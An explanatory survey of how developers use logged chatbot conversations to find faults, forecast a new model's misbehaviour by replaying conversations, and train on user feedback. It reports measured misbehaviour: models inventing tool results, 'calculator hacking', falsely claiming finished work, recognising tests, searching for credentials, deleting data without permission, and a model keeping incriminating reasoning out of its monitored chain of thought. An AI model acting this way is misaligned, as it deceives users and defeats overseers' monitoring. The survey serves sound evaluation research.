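*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 cases from a large Chinese AI assistant, gives some evidence of what dissatisfied users do. Several of the researchers work on Tencent's assistant Yuanbao. Users complain explicitly in only 11.5% of the cases, but they try to recover from the problem in 39.7%.

Even if no case contained both, at least 48.8% would contain neither, although every case came from a session with negative feedback. Searching the messages for complaints would therefore miss most of these cases. Developers could also use feedback buttons, but many people seldom press them. Users who gave little or no feedback over the previous month made up 65.6% of the benchmark, even though the researchers had selected sessions with feedback and set minimum shares for two of the groups that gave more of it.

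Factual errors account for only 6.8% of the cases, while excessive length, misunderstanding what the user wanted and leaving the task incomplete together make up 63.8%. Because of how Hong and colleagues chose their cases, these figures don't show that users fail to notice factual errors.

The researchers started with 71,221 sessions that had explicit negative feedback. After removing duplicates and unusable sessions, they had language models debate whether each remaining reply was deficient, and the models rejected about a third. The researchers then evened out the mix of tasks by limiting the common kinds and keeping all cases of the rare ones. The 6.8% is therefore the share of factual errors in a filtered and rebalanced set of disliked replies, not the assistant's error rate.

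The share of disliked replies that contain factual errors can't show, on its own, how often users notice such errors. Suppose users dislike 1,000 of 100,000 replies, and 68 of the disliked replies, or 6.8%, contain factual errors. If 136 of the 100,000 replies contain factual errors, users disliked half of those. If 6,800 do, users disliked only 1% of them.

The filter may also have affected the share. The models in the debate may have misclassified false but plausible replies as sound and discarded them. If a reply was both wrong and too long, its label may have depended on which fault stood out.

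People probably miss many factual errors. In the Oxford medical experiment, participants picked relevant conditions from a model's suggestions only slightly better than chance. Sheahan's judges also found some faults that users apparently hadn't noticed. A developer could measure how often this happens by having experts check the facts in a random sample of replies, then comparing users' reactions to the true and false ones.

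Until someone does this, ranking faults by how often users complain is risky. A wrong dose or a missed legal deadline can do far more harm than problems with length or formatting, yet the user may thank the assistant instead of complaining. Length and formatting may still deserve attention because they annoy so many people.

### Whose conversations developers keep

The results of any log analysis also depend on which conversations the developer may keep and use. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as of May 2025, and included a change that Anthropic announced that August. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot, because its written policies didn't mention the subject.

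Companies kept chats for different lengths of time. Anthropic kept them for five years, or for 30 days if the user had opted out of training. Google kept them for 18 months by default, or for three years if a human reviewer had seen them. King and colleagues list Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely. The companies may have changed these terms since.

Developers usually exclude business customers' data from training, and the Anthropic pilot also excluded it from analysis. The pilot's results therefore provide little evidence about how people use Claude through an employer's account, where the documents, tools and instructions may be quite different.

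Opting out of training doesn't always keep a person's chats out of an analysis. Sheahan's study respected users' training settings, but the appendix to the Anthropic pilot mentions such a restriction only for the coding sample. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan et al., 2025) cites a survey of 211 chatbot users in which only 7% had opted out of training. If the assistant failed these users 15% of the time and everyone else 5%, leaving them out would only lower the measured failure rate from 5.7% to 5%. Leaving them out could matter much more for a sensitive subject, such as sexual health or immigration status, if a large share of the people who ask about it opt out.

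A change in the default setting for training on chats can also look like a change in users' behavior. Until 2025, Anthropic trained on consumers' chats only if they had opted in, but it then began including them unless they opted out. A log limited to people who allow training would gain many users who are less engaged at that point, and the mix of requests could shift even if nobody's habits had changed. Policy changes are common. Tao and colleagues counted 3,463 sentence-level edits across successive versions of the policies they studied.

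Removing identifying details doesn't guarantee privacy either. For the pilot, privacy specialists at Imperial College London tried for two weeks to identify users from the published clusters and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) recovered medical details from up to 65% of the artificial chats they targeted in a local copy of Clio. They dispute that Anthropic's audit adequately rules out such leaks.

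Stronger privacy protection can make failures harder to find. Hong and colleagues had a model rewrite every user's query to remove identifying details, which may also have removed the typos, omissions and dialect that caused the assistant to fail. Systems like Clio also set a minimum group size, which hides rare faults. If a dangerous error occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a sample of 250,000 will contain two or three examples, and the system will drop them or merge them into a larger group.

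### Failures that leave no trace

Even a complete log doesn't record why a conversation ended. If the assistant wrongly tells a German tenant that she can't object by email to the termination of her lease, she may thank it and start packing. The log would look the same if the answer had been right. Tamkin and colleagues note that Clio can't observe what people do after a conversation.

Users who leave for good can even make an assistant appear to improve. Suppose 200 landlords and 800 other people each have one conversation a month, and the assistant fails 30% of the landlords and 5% of the others. The overall failure rate is 10%. If half the landlords stop using the assistant, the next month's rate falls to 7.8%, even though the assistant hasn't improved. Following the same users over time would reveal that landlords were leaving, and surveying them could help explain why.

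Harms that users welcome are also hard to find through complaints. In Sheahan's dating example, the assistant gave the user the requested help, and the person at risk of harm wasn't in the conversation. The search found this case only because the user became anxious for another reason. Someone who enjoys hearing that a bad business plan is brilliant may show no distress. Finding such cases requires checking a random sample of replies against written rules, whatever the user's mood.

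Conversation logs don't include requests that people never made. Someone who assumes an assistant won't understand her dialect may never try it, and a patient may not mention a symptom because he doesn't want a company to store that information. Developers can learn about these people only by asking them, for example in interviews that include people who don't use the assistant.

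## Replaying logged conversations to predict a new model's behaviour

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, OpenAI, June 2026) describes a method for forecasting how often a new model will fail after release. In this method, called deployment simulation, the developer cuts off real conversations with the current model after a user's message, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and grades it. Because the requests come from real users, they contain the omissions and changes of subject that most test prompts lack.

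The researchers work at OpenAI and used the company's own models, graders and private logs. Outsiders therefore can't check most of the results.

### How the simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and delete the rest. What remains is the conversation prefix.
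2. Have the new model write the next reply, with instructions and tools as close as possible to those it will have after release.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Write a grader for each fault, freeze its instructions, and measure the share of replies with that fault. This share is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

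In the paper, X → Y means that model X answers prefixes from conversations with model Y. For example, GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2 is the forecast for GPT-5.4 based on conversations with GPT-5.2. For a given fault, r(X → Y) is its rate in the simulation and r(X) is its rate once people are using X. The forecast is good if the two rates are close.

Each simulation covers only one reply. If a tenant asked GPT-5.2 about her deposit and then sent a follow-up question, GPT-5.4 receives both questions and GPT-5.2's answer to the first, and answers only the follow-up. The method can't show how she would have reacted to GPT-5.4, or whether GPT-5.4 would have built on its own earlier mistakes. In preliminary experiments, simulating more turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

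The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 200,000 came from each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, all in the "Thinking" versions that reason before answering. Williams and colleagues left out users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve models, business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the forecasts don't cover cases such as a tenant uploading her lease.

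GPT-5 Thinking graded the replies for 20 faults. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. For these nine, the grader also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

None of the 20 faults is simply giving a wrong answer. "Fabricated facts", for example, covers only cases in which the chain of thought indicates that the information is untrue. A model that told a German tenant that her email objection was invalid would not count as fabricating if its chain of thought gave no sign that this was untrue. The published forecasts therefore provide little information about concept shift, although a developer could add a grader that is given the current law.

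### Measuring rare faults

Most of these faults occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies, so a sample may contain none. A rate of zero makes it impossible to compare forecasts by dividing one rate by another. Williams and colleagues avoid this with Jeffreys smoothing, which estimates the rate from K faulty replies among N as

(K + 1/2) / (N + 1).

With no faulty replies among 200,000, the estimate is 0.25 per 100,000 instead of zero. With 20 faulty replies, it is 10.25 per 100,000 instead of 10, so the adjustment matters only for the rarest faults.

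They then measure the multiplicative error between a forecast r₁ and the real rate r₂:

max(r₁/r₂, r₂/r₁).

If the real rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 15 and 6.67 per 100,000 are both off by a factor of 1.5. Measuring error as a ratio suits rare faults because a tenfold rise from 1 to 10 per 100,000 could be serious, even though it is only 0.009 percentage points.

### Predicting which faults will become more common

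OpenAI already had a test called Challenging Prompts, made of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. It covers nine kinds of harmful content. Williams and colleagues compared its predictions with the simulation's over three releases. When a fault's real rate changed by at least 1.5×, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, and Challenging Prompts did so 54% of the time.

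These percentages are 12 and 7 correct predictions out of 13. When smaller changes are included, the results are closer, at 20 and 16 out of 27. Three of the six errors by Challenging Prompts concern extremism. No model failed any of the test's extremism prompts, so the test predicted no change for each release. The researchers reasonably counted all three predictions as wrong, since a test that every model passes can't give any warning. But without extremism, the results are 9 and 7 out of 10, which is too close to show that one method is better.

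The simulation also predicts actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, reports a median error of 1.5×. Across 60 combinations of fault and release, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But even a forecast that only got the common and rare faults roughly right would have a high correlation, because some faults are always far more common than others. GPT-5.4, for example, fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 replies and remarked on being tested in about 2.

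### Comparison with the previous model's rates

A developer could also assume, without running a simulation, that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. Williams and colleagues predicted that their forecasts for GPT-5.4 would be more accurate than this assumption, but the results did not support this prediction. The table shows three successes and three failures, as rates per 100,000 replies.

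| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for something. The real rate was 21 times the forecast, the largest error for GPT-5.4. The simulation also predicted that this behaviour would become rarer, but it became about three times as common.

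For the formal test, the researchers scored each forecast p by its negative log-likelihood,

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)],

where K is the number of faulty replies found among N replies after release. The score is lower when the forecast makes the observed count less surprising. The simulation scored better than GPT-5.2's rates on 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse, and the test gave p = 0.66. Common faults have the most influence on this average. The simulation's large gain on tool results and its large loss on fabricated facts nearly cancelled, and its loss on calculator hacking made up most of the remaining difference.

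The median multiplicative error, which gives every fault equal weight, also shows little advantage for the simulation. It is about 1.5× for both methods, calculated from the rates in the paper's appendix.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 faults whose rate changed by at least 1.5×. These are the changes a developer most needs to know about. But this comparison favours the simulation, because it includes only faults for which the old rate was a poor guide. The simulation had the smaller error for only three of the nine faults that changed less. Before release, a developer doesn't know which faults will change. The developer could reasonably investigate any fault with a large predicted change, without treating the forecast as a precise estimate.

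The forecasts for GPT-5.4 given above also date from after its release. The team registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the release, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The original forecasts did not clearly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.13), but the revised ones did (p = 0.006). After seeing the results, the team found a mistake that had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse. Correcting it raised the p-value for the revised forecasts to 0.047, which the paper says should not count as confirmation. The team also found a copying error that had made the simulation look better in the comparison with GPT-5.2's rates. The remaining results are more credible because OpenAI published these corrections.

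### Changed requests and an unfaithful test environment

A forecast can be wrong because users send different requests after the release (covariate shift), or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the released model works. For example, a web search may return different results, or the test software may handle the model's output differently.

To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own conversations after release. This simulation, GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4, uses the right requests, so any remaining difference from the real rate must come from the environment or from chance. The difference between GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.4 shows the effect of using older prefixes. In logarithms, the two parts add up to the full error:

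log [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4)] = log [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] + log [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)].

Suppose a fault occurs in 40 of every 100,000 real replies. In simulation, it occurs in 8 of every 100,000 with the new prefixes and 10 with the old ones. The simulated environment lowers the rate by a factor of five, and using old prefixes raises it by a factor of 1.25. These errors partly cancel, so the forecast of 10 is too low by a factor of four.

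For GPT-5.4, the environment caused the largest errors, including most of the error on calculator hacking. If the simulation had reproduced the environment perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from that used for real traffic, which they say they have since fixed. Calculator hacking also requires a web browser, so it is plausibly more sensitive to such differences than, say, an insult.

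This is encouraging for OpenAI, because engineers can improve a test environment more easily than they can predict what users will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out only about three months apart and did similar things, so old prefixes may have a larger effect for a model that attracts new users or new kinds of work.

### Changes during a single release

A model's failure rates also change after its release. Williams and colleagues compared weekly rates and found that the rate of a typical fault varied more within a single release than from one release to the next. The faults that varied most changed more between releases than within them. Changes in users' requests may not be the only cause of the variation within a release, because OpenAI also updates a model's standing instructions during that time.

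The forecasts used prefixes from most of the period when the previous model was in use, to cover a wide range of requests. The researchers now think that the most recent conversations might have worked better. Even recent conversations can be unrepresentative, though, because requests change with the seasons. If a developer tests a model on conversations from January and releases it in March, the test may contain too few questions about tax returns.

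The paper warns that new applications, world events and new tools can make old prefixes unrepresentative. It also says its results are not evidence that the method can withstand "step-changes in model affordances", meaning sudden expansions in what a model can do. For example, if a new model is the first that can make purchases, no old conversation contains a user asking for a refund on something the assistant bought.

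### Whether a model can recognise the simulation

A forecast could also be misleading if the model recognised the simulation as a test and behaved better than it would with real users. To measure evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 respond to real conversations, simulated ones based on its own prefixes, and traditional tests. The tests included SWE-bench, competition mathematics and scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then examined the results.

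| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A detector classifies the conversation as a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions a test of its alignment | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% in alignment tests, none in capability tests |
| The model reasons about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76.0% |

The detector relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called `solution.py`. In real traffic, it tended to flag people who were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. A commenter on the forum post *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which has the same title as the paper, suggests that models also mention tests when a tool unexpectedly fails. This could explain why these mentions were rarer in the simulation,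 but the commenter gives no data.

The similar rates don't prove that a model can't distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. A detector could flag 5% of each and still pick out the simulated one when it sees both side by side. The near-100% figures show that artificial tests are easy to recognise. OpenAI says that many of its traditional tests come from production traffic and don't have this problem, but the traditional tests in this comparison did not include Challenging Prompts, which consist of real requests. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the simulation is harder to recognise than OpenAI's other tests based on real requests.

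Apollo Research, an outside group, also found high evaluation awareness in artificial tests, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a later model. Apollo put a nearly finished version of Astra into six scenarios designed to reveal deception or sabotage. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at the "xhigh" reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting.

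These figures are based on remarks in the model's reasoning, so they can be compared with the second row of the table but not with the detector's results. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because awareness was high and the test period lasted only three days. This supports the case for more realistic tests, but Apollo did not test deployment simulation.

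### Simulating tools for coding agents

In an ordinary chat, a prefix contains nearly all the information needed to replay it. But a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls, each of which can read or change files and other systems, and it is often impossible to rebuild those systems as they were at the time. Running an unreleased agent on the live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

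Williams and colleagues instead had another language model, the tool simulator, produce the result of each call. They tested it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI's employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The tool simulator had four aids:

- the original session, so that it could repeat the real result if the new agent made the same call
- a copy of the code from that time, in which it could run commands
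- a database of tool calls and results from other sessions
- access to network services that let it read data but not change anything.

In the realism test, GPT-5.4 received the original session and a simulated one in random order and had to choose the real one. If it couldn't tell them apart, it would choose the simulated one half the time. It chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time before the tool simulator had all these aids, and 49.5% of the time afterwards.

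The 49.5% shows only that GPT-5.4 couldn't reliably tell the sessions apart. GPT-5.4 was also the tool simulator, so it may have missed some of its own mistakes. In later tests with newer agents, GPT-5.6 Sol was the judge and identified the real session about 58% of the time. The original session is also less useful to the tool simulator when the new agent takes a different approach, which is when a forecast is most needed.

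A realistic session matters only if it produces accurate failure rates. OpenAI reports that when GPT-5.4 repeated its own coding sessions with simulated tools, its rates of misbehaviour matched the real ones "just about, within error bars".

The UK's AI Security Institute also uses language models to simulate tools. In one test, reported in the Astra system card, it gave Astra a difficult cybersecurity task and simulated every tool result. Astra often considered whether its environment was simulated and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies. The institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

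### WildChat as a public substitute

Outside researchers don't have recent ChatGPT logs, but they can use WildChat, whose conversations date from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues tested this by having GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each answer the last message in 100,000 WildChat conversations, then comparing the failure rates with those in real use. Forecasts from WildChat had an average error of 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better, they were right 63.9% of the time.

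*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports the same kind of experiment with two more models, o3 and GPT-5, and gives somewhat worse figures.

| | Williams and colleagues | Sheahan and Carroll |
|---|---|---|
| Models | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | The same three, plus o3 and GPT-5 |
| Average error on misalignment faults | 2.5× | 3.6× |
| The same, with the chain of thought hidden from the grader | 3.1× | 4.0× |

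The last row is more relevant to outsiders, who usually can't see a model's chain of thought. Hiding the chain of thought increased the average error only slightly, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty. Across all faults, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An outsider could therefore use WildChat to distinguish a rare fault from a common one, but usually not to tell whether a fault's rate had doubled.

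The forecasts were worst for six faults related to agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll say the errors for these faults were about 37 times as large as for the others. The gap makes sense because about two-thirds of the sampled WildChat conversations have no more than two user messages, and few resemble an agent's work.

The 37× figure is hard to reconcile with the 3.6× in the table. Six of the eight misalignment faults are in the agentic group, and no error can be smaller than 1×. If the errors in this group averaged at least 37×, the average for all eight would be at least 28×. The post probably uses two kinds of average, one of which gives much more weight to extreme errors. WildChat is clearly weaker on agentic faults, but the 37× figure is not a good guide to how much weaker.

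WildChat can still reveal faults that its original conversations don't contain. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking on WildChat prefixes at about the same rate as in real use, although the models that wrote the original replies did not show this behaviour.

Researchers can also use a public collection to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts from 15 models by four developers, and an OpenAI model judged whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in artificial conversations, and their WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Petri is designed to find serious misconduct, so the agreement could mean that replies to WildChat prompts reflect a general tendency towards it. It could also mean that ordinary failures strongly influence Petri's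 overall scores. Sheahan and Carroll say they don't know which is right, and warn that their judge may favour OpenAI's models.

### How rare a fault the method can find

A simulation can find a fault only if it occurs in the sample. If a fault occurs in a share p of replies, the chance that N independent replies include none is (1 − p)^N. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, this must be no more than 5%:

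(1 − p)^N = 0.05, so N × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/N. With N = 100,000, p is 0.00003, or 0.003%, the figure Sheahan and Carroll give for their WildChat samples. The table applies the same formula to rarer faults.

| How often the fault occurs | Chance of at least one in 100,000 replies | Replies needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | 95% | 100,000 |
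| 1 in 100,000 | 63% | 300,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 9.5% | 3 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 1% | 30 million |

A failure that occurs once in 10 million replies would probably go unnoticed even in a simulation of a million replies. At the 18 billion messages a week that OpenAI reported for ChatGPT in 2025, it would happen about 1,800 times a week. That hardly matters if the failure is wrong formatting, but it could be a disaster if the failure is help with a violent attack. OpenAI says that other methods remain necessary for such risks, including tests with deliberately difficult prompts and attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour.

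It is also hard to estimate a fault's rate from a single case. A sample expected to contain three cases will often contain one or five by chance. Williams and colleagues therefore used a stricter standard when they checked GPT-5.4's real conversations for new kinds of misbehaviour. They assumed their audit would notice a new fault only if it appeared at least ten times, and they limited the total risk of missing any of up to ten new faults to 5%. With about 700,000 conversations, this gives a threshold rate of 0.00286%, at which a fault would appear 20 times on average. The threshold is close to 0.003% by coincidence, because the larger sample offsets the stricter standard.

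The audit of GPT-5.4's real conversations found nothing new. Calculator hacking is the only new misalignment the researchers know of in the ChatGPT traffic from these releases, and an automated audit of simulated conversations would have found it before the release of GPT-5.1. This is one success, with a fairly common fault that the team already knew about.

The calculation also assumes that the grader recognises the fault and flags nothing else. Suppose 3 of every 100,000 replies contain the fault, and the grader flags those 3 but also 10 sound replies, giving a measured rate of 13 per 100,000. If the fault is half as common in the next model, the measured rate falls only to 11.5, which looks like a 12% improvement instead of 50%.

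Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could sample more of the conversations likely to go wrong, such as those about weapons, and then use importance weighting to correct the overall rate. They note that this can't reveal a harm that arises only from an ability no earlier model had.

### Forecasts since June 2026

OpenAI published another forecast in July 2026, in its *GPT-5.6 System Card*, which uses conversations with GPT-5.5 to predict how GPT-5.6 Sol will behave in ChatGPT. OpenAI improved the comparison by running both models through the simulation and looking at the difference between them, so an error that affects both equally cancels out. For example, if the simulation detects only half of all insults, it will still correctly show that one model insults people 50% more often than the other.

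OpenAI predicted that harmful content would stay about as common overall. It expected sexual content to rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, unsafe replies about mental health to fall from 0.03% to 0.02%, and false claims to have finished work to fall by about 30%. It treated a change as significant if chance would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. If it tested about 20 faults, as in the June paper, up to two could be expected to pass by chance, so some of these changes may not be real.

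OpenAI did not check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against that model's real behaviour. It said it had changed the simulation too much for a fair comparison, and would prioritise such checks in future. The omission is serious because the main advantage of a forecast over an ordinary test score is that people can later check whether it was right.

In simulated coding sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol took severe unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored its employees' use of Sol, which gives some support to the forecast from the simulations.

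Forecasts of real use are worth having because results on deliberately difficult tests can differ from results with real users. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 – August Updates* (2026) reports that a new version of Sol scored 0.901 for safe replies in deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm, compared with 0.967 for the model it replaced. But OpenAI found no increase in undesirable replies when it tried the new version with real users. The update's contents list no simulation forecast, so it isn't known whether one would have predicted this.

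The Astra system card, from September, compares Astra with Sol on 54,218 simulated coding tasks from OpenAI's employees. A monitor, which is a model that reads the agent's reasoning and actions, flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if the two models were equally likely to be flagged. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials, such as passwords and access keys.

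Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. This is much less reassuring than the June results for GPT-5.2. Several models had produced the original sessions, so OpenAI considers the 42.6% realism score a better guide. Measuring how often Astra's reasoning shows evaluation awareness in real coding sessions would show whether the simulation or the model is responsible for the higher rate. When OpenAI counted only tasks in which neither model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags than Sol.

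That check and much of the monitoring depend on Astra writing down its suspicions. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over its chain of thought than Sol does, and is less likely to put incriminating information there. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI's tests suggest that highly destructive actions would usually be recognisable without the chain of thought, so this is a bigger concern for subtle faults, such as deliberately poor work.

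## Training on logged conversations

After a developer finds a model's fault in logged conversations, or forecasts one by replaying them, it can use the same logs as training data to correct the fault. The logs contain requests as real users phrase them, and users' reactions give some indication of which replies were good. A developer can add real requests to the training examples, train on users' corrections, or reward the replies that users approve of.

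### Adding real requests to the training mix

The most cautious method takes only the requests from the logs. The developer samples conversation prefixes, removes identifying details, and has an expert or a stronger model write a good reply to each. It then mixes these examples with the old ones. If a share λ of the mix comes from the logs, training minimises

(1 − λ) × L₀ + λ × L₁,

where L₀ is the average loss on the old examples and L₁ is the average loss on the new ones. The loss on one example is −log π(y|x), where π(y|x) is the probability that the model assigns to the good reply y after the prefix x. A higher λ fits the model more closely to real requests, at some risk of it forgetting what the old examples taught.

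Training on logged conversations addresses covariate shift. If people ask about tax twice as often as the developer expected, tax questions will take up more of the training. But the replies have to be new, because copying the assistant's old ones would teach it to repeat its mistakes, including answers based on repealed laws.

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested a version of this method in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* by training two small models on GPT-4o-mini's answers to 20,000 randomly chosen requests from WildChat. On WildBench, a test made from other real requests, Mistral-7B's score rose from −19.0 to 56.2, while Vicuna-7B's rose only from 26.0 to 28.7. Mistral's low starting score suggests that it had little earlier training as an assistant, so almost any good examples might have helped. The team didn't try invented requests, so the experiment doesn't show that real ones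 are better.

### Learning from users' corrections

Users correct assistants much more often than they praise them. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to classify the user messages in WildChat. In 26.5% of these messages, the user retried the same request with feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction.

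The team turned corrections into training data in four steps:

1. A language model finds messages that correct the previous reply.
2. Another model rewrites that reply in light of the correction.
3. A filter discards rewrites that are no better than the original, along with other low-quality examples.
4. Training makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely.

The last step uses a method called direct preference optimisation. For a conversation x, a rewrite y⁺ and an original reply y⁻, it maximises

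log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x))]).

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before training, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how sharply the model responds to each preference. Jin and colleagues also added a persona to x. The persona is a short summary of the user's preferences based on earlier conversations.

Many requests get no follow-up. For each of these, the team had the model write 64 replies and used a reward model (a model that scores replies) to rate how well each reply suited the user's persona. The highest-rated and lowest-rated replies served as y⁺ and y⁻.

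The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B in these ways and used OpenAI's o3 to judge Llama's replies against ChatGPT's original replies to 100 WildChat users.

| Training | Share of comparisons won against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without seeing the correction | 46.3% |
| Rewards that ignore the persona | 47.9% |
| Rewrites guided by the correction | 52.0% |
| Rewards based on the persona | 51.3% |

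Most of the 19.5-point gain didn't depend on users' corrections. Rewriting replies without the corrections accounts for 13.8 points, and the corrections add the other 5.7.

The gain depended heavily on the filter. In a separate comparison, Jin and colleagues measured a gain of 23.4 points with the filter and 2.5 without it. They attribute the smaller gain to low-quality prompts, harmful feedback and corrections that contradict the user's earlier requests. The filter relies on reward models, so a language model's judgement determines which corrections are kept. If users notice faults that language models can't, as the title of *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) claims, such a filter may discard some of the most useful corrections.

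The data may also have been noisier than a developer's own logs. To avoid training on ChatGPT's output, the team kept the users' messages but replaced ChatGPT's replies with new ones from Llama. The users' corrections therefore responded to replies that were no longer in the training data.

Liu, Zhang and Choi had less success with corrections. They compared training on random requests with training on requests where the user had complained about the original reply. GPT-4o-mini answered the second group twice, once from scratch and once using the complaint. The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions written by researchers, and WildBench's requests are longer and more complex.

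| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests, answered from scratch | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that drew complaints, answered from scratch | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same requests, answered using the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the complaint raised scores on the short questions but lowered them on the realistic ones from WildBench. The researchers suggest that WildBench's requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to infer unspoken wishes may follow clear instructions less closely.

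Suppose a tenant asks for a letter to her landlord, gets a polite one, and then says she wanted a firmer one. If the developer trains the model to answer her first message with the firm letter, the model learns to write firm letters for every tenant. But the polite letter was a reasonable answer to her first message, because she hadn't yet said she wanted a firm one. Personas may reduce this problem by linking the correction to the kind of user who made it. The two studies also used different filters, training methods and tests, so it isn't clear which difference explains their results.

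Corrections are also difficult to find. Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations for feedback, and had GPT-4o-mini do the same. Only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it found only 36% of the messages with feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that may make this sorting less important. It corrects the original reply using the model's own predictions after seeing the user's follow-up. When the follow-up was unrelated, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email, the method produced almost no training signal.

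### Rewarding replies that users approve

A developer can also skip the rewriting and reward the model whenever users seem satisfied. The service records each reply and the user's reaction, a program converts the reaction into a numerical reward, and reinforcement learning makes highly rewarded replies more likely. The developer then releases the new version and collects more reactions.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, retrains its models this way many times a week. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit, which she can accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

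0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only if p is above 25%, so the model learns to make a suggestion only when it is at least that likely to be accepted.

The training also requires fresh data. The direction in which to change the model's parameters θ is the average of

∇ log π(a|s) × R(s, a),

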